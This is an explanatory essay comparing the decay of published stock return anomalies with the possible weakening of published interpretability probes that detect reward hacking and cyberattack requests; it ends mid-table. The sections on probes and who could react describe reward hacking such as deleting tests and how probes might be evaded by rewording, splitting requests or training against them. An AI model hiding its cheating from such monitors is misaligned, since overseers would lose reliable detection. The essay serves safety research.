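# Do interpretability findings lose their value once published? Evidence from return anomalies, software flaws and language models

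## What return anomalies and interpretability findings are, and why publishing might weaken them

A return anomaly is a measurable trait of stocks that has predicted higher or lower returns than standard models of risk explain. Academics have published dozens of them since the late 1970s, and the extra returns tend to shrink after publication. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) found an average decline of 58%. One likely reason is that investors read the papers and trade on them. Interpretability research explains an AI model's behavior from its internal computation. It also produces signals, including some that flag deception, cheating or misuse, and researchers often publish them. If publication weakens these signals too, a laboratory that relies on a well-known one has less protection than its past test scores suggest.

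### From a ranking of stocks to a monthly return

Momentum is a simple return anomaly in which stocks that have recently done well go on, for some months, to beat stocks that have recently done badly. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993), in *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, tested it on American stocks from 1965 to 1989. In the version they examined most closely, they ranked the stocks each month by their return over the previous six months, then bought the top tenth, the "winners", and sold short the bottom tenth, the "losers". Selling a stock short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which makes money if the price falls in between. They held each position for six months, so the portfolio always contained six overlapping batches, one of which they replaced each month.

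The winners returned 1.74% a month on average and the losers 0.79%. The difference of 0.95 percentage points, or 95 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), is the long-short return. The losers rose too, so the short half of the strategy lost money, but the winners rose faster, so the strategy as a whole made a profit before trading costs. Other researchers use the same method with different cut-offs (McLean and Pontiff take the top and bottom fifths). The method lets them compare the returns associated with very different traits.

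Ninety-five basis points a month might still be nothing more than pay for taking risk. Schwert (2002), in *Anomalies and Market Efficiency*, sets out the usual check, which starts from the capital asset pricing model. In that model the only risk that earns a reward is the tendency to move with the market as a whole. The researcher fits a line to the monthly returns:

R − R_f = α + β(R_m − R_f) + ε

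Here R is the portfolio's return, R_f the yield on a Treasury bill, and R_m the market's return. Beta (β) measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, and ε is the month's noise. Alpha (α) is the part of a strategy's return that exposure to known risks does not explain. Jegadeesh and Titman found that the losers moved more with the market than the winners did, so the long-short portfolio has a negative beta and market risk cannot account for the 95 basis points.

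Schwert stresses that alpha depends on the model used to calculate it. "Value" stocks, which are cheap relative to the company's accounting worth, had a clear alpha under the capital asset pricing model. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French then added a separate risk factor for value to the model, and most of that alpha disappeared, although the stocks' returns had not changed.

Decay is a different matter, because there the returns themselves fall. McLean and Pontiff cut the history of each trait at two dates, the end of the discoverers' data and the day of publication. The fall between those dates is the out-of-sample decline. Post-publication decay is the fall after the second date, measured against the original sample. The two dates help to separate three explanations of why the trait ever predicted anything:

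- It was a fluke. Researchers who search through enough traits will find some that worked by chance, and such a trait should stop working as soon as the original data end, before most investors have heard of it.
- It is pay for risk. Publication should then change nothing, since investors who disliked the risk before reading the paper will dislike it afterwards.
- It is a mistake in prices. Readers of the paper buy the stocks that the signal favors and sell the others, prices adjust, and whoever comes later earns less. The return may not vanish altogether, because correcting the mistake costs money and carries risk.

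*Understanding Alpha Decay* describes how attempts to measure a price mistake's disappearance can mislead. As investors adopt the strategy, they push up the prices of the stocks it favors, so its recorded return looks unusually good while its future return is falling. An analyst who has only the track record may conclude that the anomaly will last.

Crowding occurs when many actors rely on the same signal, so that their gains shrink and their losses coincide. The shrinking gains are decay again, but the coinciding losses are an additional danger. When a fund has to sell its momentum stocks quickly, it pushes down the prices of the same stocks in every other momentum fund, and all the funds lose money together even if nothing has happened to the companies.

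### From a model's activations to an alarm

The developers of a neural network choose its training procedure, but this doesn't tell them what the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to find out. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations.

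A feature is a part of that computation that corresponds to a concept a person can name. Researchers disagree about which part. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an entry in a dictionary that a second network learns from the activations, and a component of a circuit. The direction is the most convenient for building detectors. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents a direction for cheating that the interpretability company Goodfire found by taking a difference of means. This method averages the activations over examples of cheating and subtracts the average over honest examples. The result points from "honest" toward "cheating", and how far new activations lie along it serves as a score.

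A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations in this way, usually with weights fitted to labeled examples. Probes became popular about ten years ago, when researchers used them to test whether a layer's activations held information about grammar or sentence length. Barez and colleagues repeat a caution from that work about how much to conclude from the mere presence of information. A probe can score well by tracking something that happened to accompany cheating in its training examples but plays no part in how the model cheats.

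*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a worked example of a probe, built to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a passing grade without doing the task, for example by deleting the test that exposes a bug. The researchers had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model (anyone can download, inspect and modify its parameters), attempt programming problems many thousands of times under prompts that permitted shortcuts. A second model, GPT-5.4, judged most of the attempts, and a shortcut counted as cheating even if it failed. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at layers 18 and 24 for each token of the answer, then averages the eight highest sums. The model already computes those activations to produce its answer, so the probe adds only about three milliseconds.

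The probe flags an attempt when its score exceeds a threshold that researchers choose. A low threshold catches nearly every shortcut but also flags many honest attempts. Researchers therefore fix the false-alarm rate first and then report the detection rate, which is the share of shortcuts flagged at that false-alarm rate. This probe caught 79% of the shortcuts with 0.1% false alarms, 92% with 1% and 99% with 5%, so a detection rate is of little use without its false-alarm rate.

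Detection and false-alarm rates need careful interpretation even when reported together. Under a neutral prompt, with tests that the model could not edit, only 0.9% of attempts were shortcuts. If the same detection and false-alarm rates held there, the probe would flag about 83 of the 90 cheats in 10,000 attempts, but also about 99 honest attempts, so most alarms would be false. The false-alarm rate also depends on which innocent cases are used. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) also allows 1% false alarms, but counts them on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, while Jiang and colleagues count theirs on honest attempts at the same sort of programming problem. Anyone who compares a detector before and after publication has to keep the proportion of cheats and the type of innocent cases the same. Otherwise, the comparison will reflect changes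 in how the detector is measured, much as alpha reflects changes in the model of risk.

### What a paper can disclose

"Publishing a finding" covers at least four different acts. A paper may disclose:

- that a mechanism exists, for instance that some internal signal accompanies cheating;
- the method that found it, in enough detail for others to repeat the search;
- a working detector, meaning the fitted weights that turn activations into a score;
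- the detector's operating details, such as the layer it reads, its threshold and its training data.

Jiang and colleagues disclose almost everything. They give the formula and the layer numbers, have released all 173,561 labeled attempts, and promise to release the fitted detectors later. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind disclose less in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes their probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They give the equations for several designs but say only that the layer they use is in "the middle of the model".

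The protection gained by withholding an item depends on what else is released and who can access the model's activations. Anybody can run Qwen3-8B, record its activations at layers 18 and 24 and fit a near copy of the probe to the released data, so withholding the fitted weights would add little more than computing time to the work. Withholding the threshold hardly matters either, because someone with a copy of the probe can try many wordings of a request and keep the one with the lowest score. By contrast, Google does not give the public Gemini's activations, so an outsider who obtained the fitted probe would have nothing to apply it to, and would probably learn more by sending requests and watching which ones go through.

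### Who could react

An investor who trades on momentum moves the prices that the signal predicts, whereas a company that runs a probe does not change the activations it reads. Publication can therefore weaken a probe only if somebody, or some later training process, responds to it. Three parties could do so.

People who misuse models have the most obvious motive. Kramár and colleagues had them in mind, and Google now runs probes of this kind in Gemini. If these people can reach a model only through a company's service, they can change only their input. They can reword a request, bury it in a huge file of harmless code, or build up to it over several turns. They might learn from a paper which of these tricks is worth the effort. With an open-weight model, they can run their own copy without the probe, so publication makes little difference to them.

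The model's developers may do more damage, despite better intentions. A developer who reads about a reliable signal for cheating could penalize the model during training whenever the signal appears. The model may then cheat less, or it may keep cheating in a way the detector no longer picks up. Jiang and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that a monitor used in training can teach a model to hide what is penalized. A developer could do this with a private detector too, but publication makes the same detector available to every developer at once, which is the closest parallel here to a crowded trade.

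The case involving later models is the most speculative of the three. Developers train new models on enormous collections of text that include research papers, so a future model could absorb a description of a detector intended for use on it. Goodfire reports that models reason about hidden tests during evaluations and copy solutions word for word from memory, which shows that text from training can spoil a test of behavior. To evade a probe, however, a model would have to use a description of its own activations to control them, and recalling an answer is no evidence that it can do this.

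### What it means for a finding to lose value

An anomaly's value is easy to state as a return in basis points a month. An interpretability finding can lose value in three ways that need not occur together.

A probe loses value in the most literal sense if its detection rate falls. For example, the probe for cheating might have detected 92% of shortcuts last year but only 60% now, at the same 1% false-alarm rate and on comparable tasks.

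A finding's explanatory accuracy can fall on newer models. For example, a paper might show that a certain direction in one model drives cheating, and that suppressing it makes the model cheat less. If the same intervention has no effect on the model's successor, the paper is still correct about the old model but explains the new one poorly. This can happen even when a probe newly fitted to the successor detects cheating well.

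The probe can also stop being useful as an independent test, and its readings may not reveal this. If a developer penalizes a model whenever the probe raises an alarm, and the alarms eventually stop, the model may have stopped cheating or the probe may no longer detect its cheating. To find out which, the developer needs a held-out detector, one not used in training. If the model has become honest, the probe has lost its value as a test because the training worked. That loss should not count as a harm from publication, whereas evasion of the probe should.

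Detectors also get worse even if nobody reads about them, because users bring new kinds of input and developers replace the underlying model. This is roughly comparable to the out-of-sample decline, the part of the fall in an anomaly's returns that comes before publication, and it has to be subtracted from the total before any decline is attributed to publication. The evidence therefore has to show whether a published finding loses detection, accuracy or independence faster than it would have if its discoverers had kept it to themselves. If it does, the evidence also has to show whose reaction was responsible and which of the four disclosures made that reaction possible.

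## Theory of when a known signal stops working

People who learn of a published signal weaken it only if they have a reason to act and can change either what the signal measures or the profit from trading on it. Economists worked out when this happens in markets, and computer scientists have since found similar conditions for classifiers, which include probes.

### Which returns publicity can remove

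In *Portfolio advice for a multifactor world*, Cochrane (1999) expects that an anomaly will disappear quickly if it is a pricing mistake and cheap to exploit, because the average investor will want to profit from it on hearing of it. Returns that compensate investors for risk should persist even after they become widely known. McLean and Pontiff trace this second expectation to the economist John Muth's 1961 rational expectations hypothesis, and extend it to returns that compensate investors for taxes or trading costs.

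Cochrane describes two further cases that make decay harder to interpret. The first is catastrophe bonds, whose holders can expect 10% to 20% a year on average but lose money if, for example, a hurricane does enough damage. Hurricanes have little to do with the rest of the economy, so an investor with many other assets takes on hardly any extra risk by adding a few of these bonds. The return is high only because few people have had a convenient way to hold them. As more funds buy the bonds, the return falls to a new, lower level, even though nobody had misjudged the risk. Cochrane thinks something similar happened to small-company stocks after researchers drew attention to their high returns around 1979 and new funds made them easy to own.

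The other case is a mistake that people keep making after they learn about it. Many people who are afraid of flying know that driving is more dangerous, and drive anyway. If investors persist in misjudging a financial risk in this way, the resulting return could last for years after it becomes public. A return may therefore shrink after publication even if it was compensation for risk, or persist even if it came from a mistake. Telling the two apart requires evidence on who traded and what it cost them, as well as the size of the decline.

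### Why part of a price mistake remains

Traders may fail to correct even an obvious pricing error. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine two identical contracts for German government bonds, one selling for 240,000 marks in London and the other for 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and waits for the prices to meet. The two exchanges together require a deposit of 6,500 marks. If the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader must immediately pay another 5,000. A trader who can't raise that money has to close the position at a loss, even though the prices would eventually have met.

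Professional traders mostly manage other people's money, which makes this worse. Their clients see the loss but don't understand the strategy, so they may withdraw just when the mistake is largest and the expected profit highest. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund's money at the end of a period is its starting money multiplied by

ax + 1 − a

where x is the fund's return (0.9 for a loss of 10%) and a measures how strongly clients react to it. Take an invented value of a = 2. A fund that starts with 100 million marks and loses 10% ends with 80 million, because it loses 10 million in the market and clients take out another 10 million. Managers who fear this will bet less from the start, which leaves more of the mistake in place.

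Research costs leave a remainder too. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, divide an asset's return into a part that traders can learn in advance by paying a cost c, and a part that nobody can foresee. Traders who don't pay can still look at the price, which rises when informed traders buy. The price also moves with random changes in supply, so they can't read it perfectly. As more traders pay for the information, the price reveals more of it to everyone else, and the advantage of having paid shrinks. The process stops when paying and not paying leave a trader equally well off. At that point, provided that some traders pay and others don't,

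1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

The left side is the share of learnable information that the price does not reveal. On the right, a is now the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance of the learnable part divided by that of the unforeseeable part. If ac is 0.05 and n is 1 (again invented values), the price does not reveal about 10.5% of the learnable information. Doubling the cost raises this to about 22%.

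Without random changes in supply, the model has no equilibrium. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay for information. The price would then reveal nothing, so information would be worth paying for.

A published anomaly fits this only loosely, but the same reasoning applies. Readers of the paper no longer have to discover the anomaly, but they still have to buy data, rank the stocks every month and trade. Publication lowers the total cost but doesn't eliminate it, so the return should shrink and need not reach zero. The remaining return mostly compensates traders for this work.

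*Understanding Alpha Decay*, by Julien Pénasse, models how falling alpha first raises the recorded return. To illustrate with invented numbers, a portfolio that pays $10 a year forever costs $100 when investors expect 10% a year, two points of which are alpha. Once competition removes the alpha, they expect 8% and the price rises to $125. Anyone who held the portfolio during the year of the rise made 35%, counting the $10 payment. If it returned 10% in each of the nine years before, an analyst would find a ten-year average of 12.5%, but a new buyer can expect only 8%.

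For the most commonly studied anomalies, Pénasse estimates that measured alpha differs from true alpha by about 1.4% a year. New and fashionable products, such as funds that invest by environmental and social criteria, may show inflated early returns for this reason (University of Luxembourg, *Understanding Alpha Decay with Prof. Julien Pénasse*, 2022). Liu, who works for an asset manager, reads the model as implying that decay starts fast and then slows, and that stronger signals lose more (*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, 2026). The second implication matters here because researchers most want to publish strong findings.

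### Traits that people can change

Investors weaken a return anomaly by competing for the same profit, which doesn't require disguising the stocks. People subject to a classifier can weaken it more directly by changing the trait it measures.

In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a remark about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it to control something. This is now called Goodhart's law. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school, so a school might use it to choose among applicants. Parents who find out can fill the attic with unread books, and the school then learns little about the child from the number.

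Robert Lucas made a related criticism of economic forecasting in 1976. Forecasters had estimated how people behaved under past policies and used the estimates to predict the effects of new ones. But people's behavior depends partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy can change the relationship the forecast relies on. The Lucas critique also applies to a detection rate measured before publication, because the people whose behavior was measured had not read the paper.

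Goodhart and Lucas give reasons to distrust a known signal, but a developer also needs to know which signals will fail. Hardt and colleagues answer this with a game between two players. The first publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects inputs. The second knows the classifier and may alter an input before submitting it, but incurs a penalty that depends on how far the input changes. The second player gets 1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. It therefore alters the input only if it can win acceptance for a penalty of less than 2.

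In some cases, the first player can allow for this in advance. Suppose the school wants the children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 40 books to any family. If the school sets the bar at 140, families that start with more than 100 will buy what they need, the others will find it too expensive, and the school will get the children it wanted. However, the honest families will have to buy books too. A developer could likewise lower a detector's alarm threshold by as much as misusers can lower their scores, but the detector would then flag innocent users whose scores fall between the new and old thresholds, unless they also reworded their requests. This solution also requires a simple cost structure, in which each input has a price regardless of where one starts. For more general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even a good approximation to the best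 classifier can be too hard to compute.

Their example is spam, where some traits are harder to change than others. A spammer can easily swap one word for another, but a message meant to spread malware is useless without the link to the malware. They tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, assuming how hard each trait would be to change. It beat a standard classifier even when they assumed only a little gaming and got the difficulty somewhat wrong. But they derived the spammers' reactions from these assumptions, so the test doesn't establish how real spammers would have behaved.

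Keeping the classifier secret gives only limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that details leak, and that outsiders can often work out the rule from who gets accepted. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models this by having the second player estimate an unpublished classifier from examples. Secrecy then makes evasion slower and less accurate, to a degree that depends on how many examples an outsider can collect.

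### When retraining keeps up

A developer whose detector has weakened will usually collect new data and retrain it. Misusers then react to the new version, the developer retrains again, and the cycle could continue forever or settle down. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when it settles. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts, as when a bank charges a risky borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.

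Their condition depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. A response has sensitivity ε if changing the model's parameters by some distance never shifts the resulting data by more than ε times that distance. (They measure the shift by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.) Repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

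The ε and β here are unrelated to those in the return equation. γ measures how sharply the training error curves upward around its lowest point, and β measures how quickly the slope of the error changes when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to about a thousandth of its initial value or less. If ε is too large, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give a toy example in which the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts one half or more, and always 1 when it predicts less, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely. Retraining a detector would also never settle if misusers could switch freely between two disguises and the developer trained only on the latest one.

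The sensitivity is closely related to how hard a trait is to change. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulated credit market, borrowers alter features such as their number of open credit lines, and each change carries a penalty equal to its square divided by 2ε. The easier a trait is to change, the larger ε is and the harder it is for retraining to catch up.

Several of the assumptions fit misuse of AI models badly. The theory assumes that people always respond to a given detector in the same way, but misusers learn and share tricks. It also assumes that the developer has correct labels for the new data. A bank eventually finds out who defaulted, but a company may never learn about misuse that its detector missed. The theory further assumes that the error has a single, well-curved minimum, which is realistic for a simple probe but not for a whole neural network. *Performative Prediction with Neural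 Networks* (2023) relaxes this requirement by making a stronger assumption about sensitivity. A stable detector is only one that the developer has no reason to retrain, so it may not be the best available, although Perdomo and colleagues show that it comes close when the sensitivity is low.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, obtains a more hopeful result for strong feedback. A platform that predicts how long people will watch a video also affects the answer, because it promotes the videos it expects to do well. Hardt assumes that the outcome has one part that the model can't influence, such as the video's quality, and another that grows with the prediction. If developers also penalize large predictions during training, each round produces

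new prediction = (stable part + b × old prediction) / (1 + d)

where b is the strength of the feedback and d the size of the penalty. With b = 3 and no penalty, any error triples every round. With d = 5 it halves, and the predictions settle at a third of the stable part. They are too small, but they rank the videos by quality alone.

Retraining can thus recover whatever part of a signal people cannot change, even if the rest responds strongly. But the theorem assumes that such a part exists and that feedback follows this simple formula. Disguised requests may not follow it, because harmless-looking requests become more suspicious once misusers start imitating them.

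### The condition for surviving publication

These results lead to a condition for a single misuser. Let v be what a successful misuse is worth to this person, p the chance that the detector catches an ordinary attempt, and q the lower chance that it catches a disguised one. Disguising the attempt takes effort worth k, and may also make the result less useful by an amount l. An ordinary attempt is worth (1 − p)v on average and a disguised one (1 − q)(v − l) − k. The signal survives if the disguise doesn't pay, which means that

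k + (1 − q)l ≥ (p − q)v

The left side is the cost of disguise and the right side is the gain from evading the detector. Suppose v is $1,000, p is 80% and q is 20%, so the gain is $600. If the disguise takes $50 worth of effort and doesn't make the answer less valuable, the misuser will use it. If it also reduces the value of the answer from $1,000 to $200, the cost is $50 plus 80% of $800, or $690, and the misuser won't use it. A penalty for getting caught, such as losing an account, makes disguise more attractive to those who keep misusing the model, though it may persuade others to stop.

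When avoiding detection requires giving up the misuse itself, l equals v, and the condition holds no matter how little effort the change takes. The malware link comes close to this case. So does a true risk premium, because nobody can collect it without bearing the risk.

How long a probe keeps working depends largely on whether the model needs the internal signal to misbehave. A probe that detects the vocabulary of cyberattacks is easy to evade by rewording, while one that detects something the model must compute to write a working attack should last longer. An experiment in which suppressing a direction reduces cheating is evidence that the model needs that direction for the way it cheats now, but it may be able to cheat in another way that doesn't.

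Publication lowers the cost of finding a disguise, which is part of k. Suppose the misuser in the example would have needed $2,000 of trial and error to discover that rewording works. That is more than the $600 at stake, so the detector worked against them until a paper explained the trick. A group planning a thousand attempts would spend only $2 per attempt on the same search, so it would have found the trick without the paper. Publication therefore matters most for people who could easily carry out a disguise but could not afford to search for one. It makes little difference if the signal is expensive to alter even with full knowledge, or if anybody can defeat it after a few tries.

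### An illustrative detector

The effect on the overall detection rate follows from how many misusers adapt. Take an invented detector that catches 80% of misuse before publication. Afterwards, a share r of misusers both know about it and can adapt, and it catches only 20% of their attempts. If everyone makes the same number of attempts, the new detection rate is

0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r = 0.8 − 0.6r

At r = 0.3 the company catches 62% of misuse attempts, down from 80%. Missed attempts rise from 20 in every 100 to 38, so nearly twice as much misuse gets through. Correct alarms would also fall by 22.5%. If the company watched only the alarms, it could easily conclude that misuse had declined, much as an analyst can mistake the repricing of an anomaly for continued success.

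Publication may not account for the whole 18-point drop. If a tenth of misusers would have found the weakness on their own, detection would have fallen to 74% anyway, and publication accounts for the other 12 points. The calculation also assumes that all misusers make the same number of attempts. If the 30% who adapt make 60% of the attempts, the detector catches only 44% of attempts. Those who adapt may also be the most capable and dangerous misusers, which a detection rate doesn't reflect.

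The formula leaves out the company's response. The company might patch the weakness, for instance by checking whole conversations when misusers have learned to split a request across several messages. It might also retrain the detector on disguised attempts. If retraining raised detection among the adapters from 20% to 60%, the overall rate at r = 0.3 would recover to 74%, though perhaps with more false alarms. The adapters could then look for another disguise, and a single value of r can't describe this back-and-forth.

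The calculation also leaves out how developers and models react. The 80% may rise or fall if a developer trains a model against the published detector, or if a later model learns about the detector from its training text. Either change would affect misusers who have never heard of the paper, so detection could fall even if r is zero.

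## What happens to stock return anomalies after publication

Return anomalies make a good test of these predictions because American stock prices go back to 1926, so many anomalies can be followed both before and after publication. McLean and Pontiff followed 97 anomalies from 80 studies, using data through 2013. They included only studies in peer-reviewed journals that used publicly available data and found results statistically significant at the 5% level. On average, an anomaly had 27 years of data in the original study, 56 months between the end of those data and publication, and 13 years of returns after publication.

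### Splitting the decline

McLean and Pontiff fitted one equation to the monthly returns of all 97 anomalies:

R = a + b₁S + b₂P + e

R is the long-short return of one anomaly in one month, and a is that anomaly's average return over its original sample. S is 1 in the months between the end of that sample and publication, P is 1 in the months after publication, and both are 0 otherwise. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ measure how far returns in those two periods fell below their original level, and e is noise.

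The average anomaly earned 58.2 basis points a month in its original sample. The estimate of b₁ is −15.0 basis points and that of b₂ is −33.7, which gives:

- out-of-sample decline: 15.0 / 58.2 = 26%
- post-publication decay: 33.7 / 58.2 = 58%
- difference between the two: (33.7 − 15.0) / 58.2 = 32%

An anomaly that began at 58.2 basis points thus earned about 43 before publication and 24 or 25 after. McLean and Pontiff statistically rejected both the hypothesis that publication has no effect and the hypothesis that it eliminates the return.

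They treat 26% as the most that statistical bias can explain. Anomalies that were flukes should already have disappeared before publication, but by then some investors have also seen drafts or attended seminars, and their trading lowers returns too. They therefore attribute at least 32% to trading by investors who learned of the anomaly from the published paper.

Both bounds are uncertain. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, point out that less than five years of returns per anomaly leaves a standard error of about ten percentage points. Loosely speaking, bias could account for anything from 0% to 46% of the original return. The 32% is a lower bound only if nothing else reduced returns between the two periods. Trading became much cheaper over these decades, and the 32% would include any decline this caused.

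The timing of the decline doesn't quite fit a statistical fluke, which should disappear as soon as the original data end. In the first year after that, returns were about as high as before. They then dropped by more than 20 basis points and stayed there until two years after publication. In the third and fourth years after publication they were 41 and 43 basis points below the original level, in the fifth only 21, and after that 34. The delay could arise because investors need time to find a paper and raise money, or because of the repricing in Pénasse's model, which keeps recorded returns higher while alpha is falling. Each yearly figure is noisy, though, as the jump in the fifth year suggests.

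The shape of a decline in returns can't identify its cause either. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) re-examines an earlier attempt to infer crowding from a curve fitted to falling returns, and concludes that decay alone doesn't establish crowding. Establishing it requires evidence about trading.

### Whether readers traded

McLean and Pontiff looked for such evidence in the trading of stocks that investors would buy or sell to exploit each anomaly. Adjusted for the general growth of trading, the number of these shares traded was roughly 19% higher after publication than in the original sample. Half of that increase occurred before publication.

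Short interest, the share of a company's stock that investors have sold short, is more informative because it shows which way people bet. In the original samples, it was 0.14 percentage points higher among stocks with low predicted returns than among those with high predicted returns. After publication, the gap was about 0.46 points, three times as large. Investors were betting in line with the papers' predictions, and a published anomaly's returns also began to move with those of other published anomalies. However, short selling grew everywhere over this period, and McLean and Pontiff did not adjust for that growth, so the gap could have tripled just because investors shorted three times as much of every stock.

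Stronger anomalies lost more of their monthly return in basis points after publication, but not a larger share of it. McLean and Pontiff's estimates imply that an anomaly that originally earned 100 basis points a month lost about 55, while one that earned 30 lost about 17, which is about 55% in both cases. The larger losses fit the idea that traders go where the profit is, but luck would also produce them, because the anomalies with the highest recorded returns have, on average, had the most luck. Stronger anomalies also fell further before publication, at nearly the same rate per basis point of original return.

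If traders are correcting pricing mistakes, they should correct them most thoroughly in stocks that are cheap to trade. Anomalies made up of large, easily traded stocks did earn less after publication than those made up of small, obscure ones, but they had mostly earned less before publication too. McLean and Pontiff used six measures of how costly a portfolio is to trade, and publication widened the difference by a statistically significant amount on only one, the dollar value of trading. The result is good evidence that trading costs allow pricing mistakes to persist, but it does little to show that publication exposes those mistakes.

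Comparing returns before and after publication ignores how much attention each paper received. To account for this, Shanaev and Ghimire (2021), in *Efficient Scholars*, counted articles and citations on Google Scholar for ten well-known anomalies, such as the tendency of stocks to do well in January. They found that academic attention explained the shrinking returns better than a time trend, sampling bias or trading by institutions did. Once they allowed for attention, institutional trading had no significant effect. That is odd if papers reduce returns by prompting people to trade, but their measure of institutional trading, which relies on investment funds, may miss the traders responsible.

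### Other collections and other countries

Chen and Zimmermann maintain an open dataset that lets anyone repeat such tests. The version in their review contains 207 anomalies from 140 papers, rebuilt with the original methods. The rebuilt results closely match the published ones, which rules out widespread errors or fabrication by the original researchers. In the first three years after the original data end, the anomalies kept 74% of their returns, the same share that McLean and Pontiff found for the period between the end of the data and publication.

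This seems to conflict with a 2020 study by Hou, Xue and Zhang, which reported that most anomalies fail to replicate. Chen and Zimmermann reply that only about 26% of the strategies in that study were clearly significant in the original papers. A weak result for the others is therefore not a failed replication.

They also estimate luck without waiting for new data. Their method uses the t-statistic, an anomaly's average return divided by the standard error of that average. Each t-statistic is the sum of a true part and noise, and the noise has a variance of 1 by construction. If the true parts vary across anomalies with variance σ², the best guess of the true part is

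(1 − 1/(1 + σ²)) × t

When t-statistics vary far more than noise alone would explain, most of each one must be real. Chen and Zimmermann estimate σ at about 3, which implies that luck makes up a tenth of the typical published result. Three separate teams using more elaborate models estimate luck's share at 10% to 15%. If these estimates are right, 43 to 48 percentage points of McLean and Pontiff's 58% decline reflect a real fall in returns, though publication may not have caused it.

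Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, built 241 anomalies in 39 countries with data from 1980 to 2015 and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. Their US results closely matched the earlier finding. Average returns fell from 74 basis points in the original sample to 47 between the end of that sample and publication, then to 29 after publication, and they estimate the post-publication decay at 62%. Outside the United States, the change after publication ranged from a fall of 19% to a rise of 42%, depending on how they grouped the countries and weighted the stocks.

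Foreign returns are also a good check on luck, because nearly all the discoverers had searched American data. A pattern that appeared there by chance shouldn't recur in Germany or Japan. Jacobs and Müller found that, after the original samples ended, anomalies in the major foreign markets earned about two-thirds of what they had originally earned in America. Luck therefore explains at most about a third of the original American returns, and less if American researchers picked the traits that work best in America.

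Jacobs and Müller suggest that even the decline in American returns before publication came mostly from trading, since foreign returns didn't fall at that point. This is less convincing, because if nobody searched the foreign data for anomalies, selection for lucky results wouldn't have inflated foreign returns. They would then have held steady whether or not the American returns were inflated.

Anomalies survived in foreign markets even though investors there could read the same journals as Americans, so publicity alone evidently doesn't erase an anomaly. Jacobs and Müller tested whether the foreign anomalies survived because they were smaller or harder to trade. They compared anomalies that had earned at least 50 basis points both in the United States and abroad, with a difference of less than 25 basis points, and kept only companies larger than the New York Stock Exchange median. With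 all stocks weighted equally, returns then declined by 76% to 82% in the United States and by 25% to 38% abroad. Matching narrowed the gap between the American and foreign declines but didn't close it, and the foreign decline was not statistically significant in most versions of the test.

Something other than company size must keep traders out of foreign markets, and restrictions on short selling are a likely reason. Where investors could sell short, the change after publication was about 15 basis points more negative than where they could not. Poorer data, currency risk and rules about what funds may hold could also contribute. Someone who wants to misuse a model and has read about a detector, but cannot access the model's activations, is like an investor who has read about an anomaly but cannot sell short.

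### Costs, company size and the years after 2005

Most of these studies measure returns before trading costs. *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (Chen and Velikov, 2023) subtracts the cost of the bid-ask spread from the returns of 204 anomalies. The spread is the difference between what a buyer pays and what a seller receives at the same moment, so replacing one stock with another of similar liquidity costs about one spread. Each month, the typical strategy replaces about a fifth of the stocks it holds and a fifth of those it has sold short. At the average post-publication spread of 85 basis points, this costs roughly 30 basis points a month.

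The table shows Chen and Velikov's averages, in basis points a month, for the strategies as the original papers describe them. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Period | Return before costs | Trading cost | Return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 68 | 74 | −7 |
| After publication | 28 | 30 | −1 |
| After publication, from 2006 on | 19 | 24 | −5 |

In all three rows, the return is close to the cost of collecting it. This could mean that traders have always corrected price mistakes until doing so was no longer profitable, and that returns fell only because trading got cheaper.

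But few professionals would trade this wastefully. Chen and Velikov also tried up to 21 cheaper versions of each strategy, for example by trading less often or avoiding stocks with wide spreads, and kept whichever had earned the most after costs in the original sample. These versions earned 44 basis points after costs in the original sample, 9 after publication, and 4 in the published months after 2005. Some of the 44 is luck, since they were picked with hindsight. Even so, returns before costs fell by 45 basis points after publication, from 61 to 16, while costs fell by only 10, from 17 to 7, so narrower spreads alone can't explain the fall in returns. Borrowing shares to sell short costs another 10 to 20 basis points a month on average, which would probably wipe out the remaining 4.

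The most recent evidence is even worse for managers of large funds. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) divided the returns of about 200 anomalies by period and company size. The larger companies are those that make up the top 90% of the market's value, in practice close to the 3,000 largest. Each cell gives the median anomaly's monthly return in basis points, before costs, followed by the share of anomalies with a positive return.

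| Period | All stocks | Larger companies only |
|---|---|---|
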